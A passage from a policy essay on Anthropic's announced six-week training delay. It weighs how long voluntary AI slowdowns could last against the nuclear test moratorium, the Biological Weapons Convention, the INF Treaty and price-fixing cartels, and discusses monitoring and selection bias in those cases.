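The delay Anthropic announced in November is more unusual because nothing had gone wrong. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. It also reports that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about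 twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as twelve weeks would have in 2025. Anthropic will recover some of it because smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Outsiders can't check the delay directly because, as techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. It had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could get the company sued. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Outsiders could notice these staff moves more easily than a change to an internal start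 date.

Companies can therefore stop without an agreement, at least briefly. But the training pauses with a known or planned length have lasted between 11 days and about two months, no longer than the "few months" that Amodei says separate the leading American companies. A company that stops for less time than its lead may not lose its place, so these pauses are little evidence of what it would do once a rival had caught up. They also did not lead rivals to pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggests that Anthropic was able to accept its delay partly because safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn. If so, the two companies slowed down together by accident, and neither has any reason to expect it to happen again.

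### Rivals that did limit themselves together

| Limit | Terms | Monitoring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union stop test explosions, without signing anything | Each side's own instruments | The Soviet Union resumed after 34 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | No development, production or stockpiling of biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
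| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | No American or Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections for 13 years, then satellites and intelligence | The parties destroyed 2,692 missiles, and the treaty collapsed decades later |
| Business cartels | Competitors limit output or fix prices | Shared sales figures, sometimes audits | About five years on average |

The three nuclear powers each stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, as talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva. The moratorium was fragile from the start. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in the first days of November, after the talks had opened, and at the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, promising only to give notice first. Even so, none of the three resumed for nearly three years. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that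 it would test again, and two days later it did. The United States responded with an underground test on 15 September.

Incentives had changed by then. France, which was not part of the moratorium, had tested its first bomb in February 1960. The crisis over Berlin gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a reason to show strength, and his scientists had new designs that they could prove only by testing. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. All countries together conducted 178 tests in 1962, up from 116 in 1958, the busiest year before the moratorium. The moratorium had stopped explosions but not design work, much as a pause in AI training might leave companies free to accumulate chips and algorithms.

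American officials worried that the Soviet Union would cheat on the nuclear test moratorium, mostly by testing secretly underground. In August 1961, a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky was considering whether it had done so, but had no proof. The Soviet Union then resumed testing openly. In his *Memoirs* (1990), the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov recalls that Khrushchev told him and his colleagues on 10 July that tests would resume, seven weeks before the first one. Instruments for detecting explosions could not have revealed that decision. President Kennedy concluded in 1962 that the United States should never again offer an "uninspected moratorium". But inspectors looking for hidden tests might not have helped much. Watching the known test sites for preparations might have helped, as might an agreed notice period.

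**The Biological Weapons Convention.** A member of this treaty that suspects another of violating it can consult that country or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the treaty in 1972 and within two years had created Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that hid part of its weapons work. At its peak, the whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

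The two superpowers' incentives differed from the outset. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, before any treaty, because the United States had nuclear weapons and its military saw little use for biological ones. The United States would probably have held back whatever the Soviet Union did. Soviet leaders saw more to gain, and some people working for them also assumed that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, who rose to be Biopreparat's second-in-command, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon's announcement. The treaty gave the United States no way to prove its compliance, so complying did little to reassure the Soviets.

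An early sign of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The US government asked for an explanation in 1980, and the Soviet government blamed infected meat. Some Western scientists found that plausible, and without inspectors the argument went on for years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted the military cause of the outbreak in 1992, and in 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Pasechnik exposed the programme 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and it had a far larger workforce than a hidden AI project might need.

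The convention survived, and more than 180 countries now belong to it. But duration alone is a poor measure of success, because an agreement can last for decades while one of its main parties breaks it on a vast scale.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, did much better at first. American and Soviet inspectors watched missiles being destroyed, visited declared bases at short notice and kept permanent posts outside a missile factory in each country. By June 1991 the two sides had eliminated every missile the treaty covered. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

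The violation came later and involved a new weapon, the 9M729 cruise missile. The treaty let a party test a sea-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land, even at long range. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said he believed Russia had used this rule to hide the violation. By his account, Russia began flight tests in the late 2000s, firing the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km and then from a mobile one to distances under 500 km. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they gave Russia a banned mobile missile. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations of its own.

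Years before the INF Treaty ended, both sides objected that it did not bind other countries. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that countries near Russia's borders were building missiles the treaty banned Russia from having. The United States had the same complaint about China. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, estimated that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. In this case monitoring gave warning about five years before the United States withdrew in August 2019. The warning achieved little because the treaty offered no response between complaining and leaving, and by then both parties valued the limits less than they once had.

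**Cartels.** Companies that fix prices have a clear incentive to cheat, since each can profit by secretly selling more than its share. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a review of the evidence by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, found that cartels lasted about five years on average, but that average combines cartels that collapsed almost at once with others that lasted a decade or more. Cheating sometimes brought cartels down, but more often they failed because new competitors entered or because members couldn't agree on how to adjust their bargain when the market changed.

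The European and Japanese members of the vitamin C cartel began fixing prices in 1991 and gave up in 1995, after Chinese producers outside the cartel had undercut them. Over the same years, the cartel in citric acid, a food additive, expected its own members to exceed their quotas and planned for it. Members reported their sales to one another each month, and a company that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy from those that had sold less. This gave the cartel a way to deal with cheating without starting a price war.

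In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow studied international cartels that authorities had punished between 1990 and 2007. The cartels had lasted about eight years on average. Those with a compensation scheme like the one for citric acid were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, because a cartel already in trouble has more cheating to retaliate against. The result still supports mild, automatic remedies over dramatic ones.

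If the risk of breakdown were constant, a cartel with an average life of five years would have about a 14% chance of lasting ten. Plan A gives its agreement roughly a 52% chance of getting through a decade in good condition, which implies an average life of about 15 years, three times that of the average cartel. That estimate may be right, since governments have tools that price-fixers lack. The risk isn't constant, though. Suppose half of all cartels lasted one year and half lasted nine. The average would be five, but a cartel that got past its first year could expect eight more. We might similarly learn a lot about how long an AI slowdown will last from its first year or two.

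### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of this cheating brought a country close to outright victory. The Soviet tests of 1961 did not disarm the United States, which could resume its own. The biological weapons stayed in storage, and one new cruise missile hardly changed the balance between two countries with thousands of nuclear warheads. The other side could find out late without disaster. In both treaty cases, about five years passed between the first violation and the first public accusation, although governments may have known more than they said. Monitoring that slow would be useless against an AI breakout, which in Gan's main example leaves at most a year to respond.

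A secret AI model would be useful from the first day, unlike a weapon in a bunker. Biological research comes closest to AI in one respect, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons and an outsider may not be able to tell which. The INF Treaty covered missiles, which are much easier to count, so its early success is encouraging for limits on chips and data centres but is little evidence about limits on algorithms.

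An AI slowdown would have some advantages over a price-fixing cartel. Cartel members must hide from the law and can't ask a court to enforce their bargain, whereas a slowdown could be public and backed by governments. Parties that are afraid enough of AI destroying them and everyone else would also have a reason to hold back that price-fixers never had.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

Three of these four comparisons are famous partly because they ended badly, but nuclear testing also includes a more successful halt. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, and the United States carried out its last test of the century in 1992. Both then went more than thirty years without an acknowledged nuclear explosion, although the treaty banning all tests never came into force. By then each had hundreds of tests behind it and was learning to study warheads by computer, so another test was worth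 much less than in 1961. Instruments had also improved. The first moratorium lasted only three years, so looking at either one alone would give a misleading estimate of how long informal halts last.

A pause can also end because it succeeded, and a list of agreements that broke down would leave out such cases. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. They met at Asilomar in California the following February, agreed on safety precautions, and resumed most of the work. This pause is a poor model for AI companies in 2026, because it was short, the field was small, and few of the scientists had money at stake.

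The evidence is selective in ways that choosing different cases cannot fix. Levenstein and Suslow's second study includes only cartels that authorities caught, and nobody knows how long the others lasted. Undetected violations count as compliance, so the record of arms control probably overstates compliance. Governments also tend to sign agreements they think they can monitor, as Coe and Vaynman found for the Cold War. Inspectors counted missiles successfully, but both sides had already judged that missiles could be counted, and no government has yet made that judgement about AI research.
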